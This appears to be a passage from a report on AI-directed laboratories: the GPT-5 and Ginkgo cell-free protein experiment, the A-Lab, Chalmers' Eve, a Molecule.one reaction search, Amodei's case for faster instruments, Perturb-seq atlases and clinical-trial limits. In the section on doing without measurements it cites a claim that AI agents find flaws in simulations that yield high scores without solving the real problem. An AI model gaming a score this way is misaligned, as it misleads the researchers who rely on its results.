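GPT-5 did contribute ideas of its own, though, suggesting several of the rival recipe's cheap ingredients before it had the paper. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. One contained only glucose and ribose because of a unit conversion mistake.

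Yields in the 384-well plates were a doubtful guide to the final test, in which staff made the most promising mixtures by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. Of the six finalists, the mixture with the lowest cost in tubes had the lowest yield in plates, and the one with the highest yield in plates came fifth in tubes. Six mixtures with large measurement errors are weak evidence, but the plate readout that guided the search was evidently not a close proxy for the result that the team reported.

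The team also tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins. Six yielded enough to show up on a gel, a standard laboratory check, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one cell-free system, and that people had to improve protocols and handle ingredients. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls these limitations significant. Because both companies sell what the experiment demonstrated, independent replication would be more valuable than usual.

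### Newer laboratories

By late 2026 AI-directed laboratories were working on several other kinds of problem. In May, researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University described PoLARIS, which makes lead-free nanomaterials in small droplets that flow past a detector. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, it ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, to make the materials brighter. The A-Lab took about 70 minutes per recipe. Droplets avoid the weighing, long heating and grinding that powders need, much as reading clusters on a surface removed the need for gels in sequencing.

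At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a robot called Eve, originally built for drug discovery, now studies yeast. Wik (2026) presents the system for the university in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, and The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* gives more detail. A logic program searched for patterns in about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. These patterns, together with chemical measurements, led to 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. A language model then helped design the experiments and translated them into instructions for the robots.

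The researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids and tested them on yeast under chemical stress. They found, for example, that aminoadipate, a chemical relative of the amino acids, partly protected the cells from formic acid. People still did some of the physical work and set the limits of the research. The findings are new but small, and generating hypotheses was much easier than testing them.

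The chemistry company Molecule.one and Google reported on a search for a new reaction that would remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join the two parts on either side of it, which would be useful for making drugs. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, which relies on the company's account, says that work began on 2 October 2026 and that Google's model Gemini 4 Argon and the company's own platform produced an idea within three days. On 12 October they planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists corrected the plan.

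Most of the first experiments failed because two of the starting materials were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. One experiment without the troublesome material worked. The team replaced that material, and 37 of the next 96 attempts gave the desired product. By 1 November the chemists had confirmed that the reaction worked on a wide range of starting materials.

Writing the plan in half an hour, the most striking figure in that account, sped up the project only modestly. If a chemist would have needed a week to write it, the project would have taken about 37 days instead of 30, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Finding the idea in three days may have saved more time, but there is no record of how long chemists would have taken to find it.

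### Matches and mismatches

The earlier cases suggested eight features that might explain why some instruments transformed a field. For AI-directed laboratories, it is too early to judge two of these, public funding and growing demand. The table scores the three laboratories with the best-described methods on the other six, and adds two of the conditions that separated the successes from the disappointments.

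| Feature | A-Lab | Cell-free protein | Yeast laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples can be made uniform | No | Yes | Yes |
| Digital readout with a known error rate | Digital, error rate disputed | Yes | Partly |
| Process can be miniaturized and run in parallel | Little | Yes | Partly |
| One agreed measure of progress | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Compulsory open deposition | No | No | No |
| Readout that many other experiments can use | Partly | No | Partly |
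| Result answers the user's question | Partly | For one protein | Unclear |
| Next item needs little extra work | No | Yes, for another mixture | Yes, for another chemical |

The cell-free project looks most like fragment screening. The team measured one well-behaved system throughout, so the setup work was spread over nearly 30,000 mixtures. The plates contained known amounts of the glowing protein, so the team could convert brightness into grams. A new protein may need its own round of optimisation, just as a fragment screen needs new crystals for each protein.

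The A-Lab has more in common with the PSI. Each target needs its own starting powders and temperature, and the A-Lab tested about ten recipes for every compound it made. But its failures are easier to fix. The PSI lost proteins evenly across four steps, while 11 of the A-Lab's 17 clear failures involved reactions that were too slow. Staff obtained two more targets by regrinding some of these samples by hand and heating them further. A robot that could regrind and reheat might recover others.

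The dispute over the A-Lab was largely about its readout. Genome centres could trust the Phred program because its stated error rates matched the actual ones across laboratories and chemistries. The A-Lab had no comparable check, so nobody knew how often its software misidentified a powder until people went through the patterns by hand. They could do this because the team had published its data, although no rule like the PDB's requires laboratories to deposit such data.

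AI-directed laboratories also lack a common measure of progress. One reports compounds made, another dollars per gram, and a third hypotheses tested. Sequencing centres could compare their cost per base with one another's and from year to year, but no such figure shows whether AI-directed laboratories as a group are improving.

### Whether the AI's choices matter

These laboratories could produce more results because their AI chooses experiments well or simply because their robots run many experiments around the clock. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, favours the second explanation for his own project. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an investor's summary of an interview with him, attributes the project's result to running experiments 24 hours a day and sharing data across many hypotheses, not to being smarter than scientists. It also says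 that automation can shift research spending from 95 per cent overhead, such as staff and space, to 90 per cent chemicals. If Kelly is right, these laboratories would resemble the genome centres of the 1990s, whose main achievement was to run a known procedure cheaply and reliably.

A team would have to give GPT-5, an ordinary optimisation program and a random search the same number of plates to separate the two explanations. Smith and colleagues instead compare their mixtures with a published recipe, a comparison that does not show how much the choice of experiments contributed.

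Researchers can also shuffle the results before giving them to the AI. A system that learns from its experiments should then choose differently, while one that relies on its training will make much the same choices. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) cites a 2025 study that tried this on language-model agents that choose genes and molecules to test, and found them insensitive to the feedback. Newer models may do better. The A-Lab's six extra compounds are more direct evidence that learning from results can help, and they came from a specialised program based on reaction thermodynamics.

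A language model's errors also do more harm when it controls a laboratory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a false sentence is undesirable, but a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment or waste scarce material. Ginkgo's system checked every design against a fixed set of rules before running it, and about half of the designs were surplus because the team expected some to fail.

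### Inventing new instruments

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for faster instruments in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology, and that many of them are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR. He guessed that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

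His main reason is that these discoveries seem to be limited by talent. The same researchers often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about parts of the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but no one used it to edit genes for about 25 years. If someone could have had the idea much sooner, many capable AI systems might make the next such discovery quickly.

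The history of sequencing is less encouraging. Nanopore sequencing took 20 years to go from its first grant to a commercial machine, even though the idea already existed, and Solexa took eight years from its founding to reach the same point. AI could shorten this work by suggesting better designs, but each design still has to be built and tested.

Amodei's argument is thus strongest for tools that use something nature already provides, as CRISPR does, and weaker for tools that need long engineering. None of the laboratories described here has invented a measuring instrument. The Molecule.one reaction comes closest because it is a new method that other chemists could use, but it does not measure anything.

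In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports criticism of AI companies for presenting their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like the microscope. The critics say that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. If they are right, sequencing and cryo-EM are good precedents for AI, but history is a much less useful guide if AI systems can replace the people who use the instruments.

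### Doing without some measurements

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can replace measurements, but even there the number of new experimental structures stayed about the same. In materials science, Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) reports that outside researchers have already made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cites Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that the candidates were at once new, credible and useful. When few predictions have been checked, they can replace measurements only if their error rate is known.

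Several organisations are now producing data specifically to train AI, and the largest such collections in biology may be Perturb-seq atlases like those that Xaira Therapeutics has released and Illumina is building. Like the PDB, these atlases contain many digital results from experiments that follow a similar procedure.

Channing and Ghosh list traits that make a scientific problem suitable for AI: systematic data, clear measures of success, well-understood uncertainty, repeatable experiments, and simulations that can supply extra examples. Protein structure prediction had most of these by 2018. The atlases have systematic data and repeatable experiments, but nobody can simulate a cell well enough to supply extra examples. Channing and Ghosh add that current attempts to build "virtual cells" often rely only on gene activity and ignore mechanical forces and cell positions.

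An entry in the atlases also applies less widely than one in the PDB. A protein usually has much the same structure in every laboratory that solves it, so other laboratories can use one good structure. Perturb-seq results differ between cell types and conditions, so an atlas needs a separate entry for each combination. A program may need far more data before it can predict the missing entries.

So far the programs have done poorly against simple rules. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five large models trained on single-cell data and two other neural networks. One task was to predict what happens when researchers turn up two genes at once. The simple rule adds the effects of turning up each gene alone:

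effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B

An effect here is the change in another gene's activity on a logarithmic scale. If gene A raises that activity by 1.5 units and gene B lowers it by 0.5, the rule adds the two effects and predicts a rise of 1. The rule cannot account for any interaction between the two genes, yet every model made larger errors. On a second task, predicting the effect of genes missing from the training data, no neural network consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average of the known effects.

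The same study gives some support to atlas builders. The linear model improved when given perturbation data from another cell type, and much less when given ordinary single-cell data, so measurements of deliberately altered cells seem to be the right kind to collect. The tests came before the largest atlases, so they cannot show how well a model trained on billions of cells would do. Success may also take time, as it did in CASP, which ran for 26 years before AlphaFold 2's result.

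Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a more general reason for caution in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). Past data reveal correlations under past conditions and cannot by themselves predict what a new intervention will do. Simulations let researchers intervene, but they are often crude, and AI agents are particularly good at finding flaws that give a high score without solving the real problem. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using both past data and simulations to narrow down the candidates before an experiment.

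### Limits outside the laboratory

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that as ideas become nearly free, the cost of testing them will hold science back. Without large investments in equipment, automating the generation of ideas would "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". They expect fields that can check results by computer to advance faster than those that need scarce materials, particle accelerators or patients.

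In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new technology spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change the way they work, especially where mistakes endanger lives. On this view, a hospital or a regulator would limit the effect of a laboratory even if the laboratory improved overnight. Channing and Ghosh see institutional limits within research as well. Good data can remain useful for decades after a model is obsolete, but universities reward new models more than well-kept data, a pattern to which the PDB was an exception.

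Amodei anticipated part of this objection. His essay lists the slow pace of experiments on living things, missing data and human institutions among the limits on AI, and argues that a capable AI would find ways round some of them over time. He also blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The statistics support him up to a point. For a trial that compares two groups, a common rule of thumb is

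patients needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal spread of results between patients. A drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while one with d = 0.4 needs about 100. Doubling a drug's effect therefore cuts the trial to a quarter of its size, which would save more than any laboratory robot.

Better drugs do not shorten every part of a trial, since doctors may have to wait years to see whether a treatment prevents a disease or has late side effects. Tomašev and colleagues add that suitable volunteers are harder to find for treatments designed for narrow groups of patients. The argument then depends on whether AI can find drugs with much larger effects, which depends more on how well laboratory tests predict a drug's effects in patients than on how many tests a robot can run.

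Channing and Ghosh report that ISM001-055, an AI-designed drug from Insilico Medicine, took less than 18 months to develop, at about a tenth of the usual cost, and had positive results in phase II trials. Even if every drug could reach its first trial in 18 months, the whole path to approval would be only 1.2 to 1.5 times faster, because clinical development would still take its usual time.
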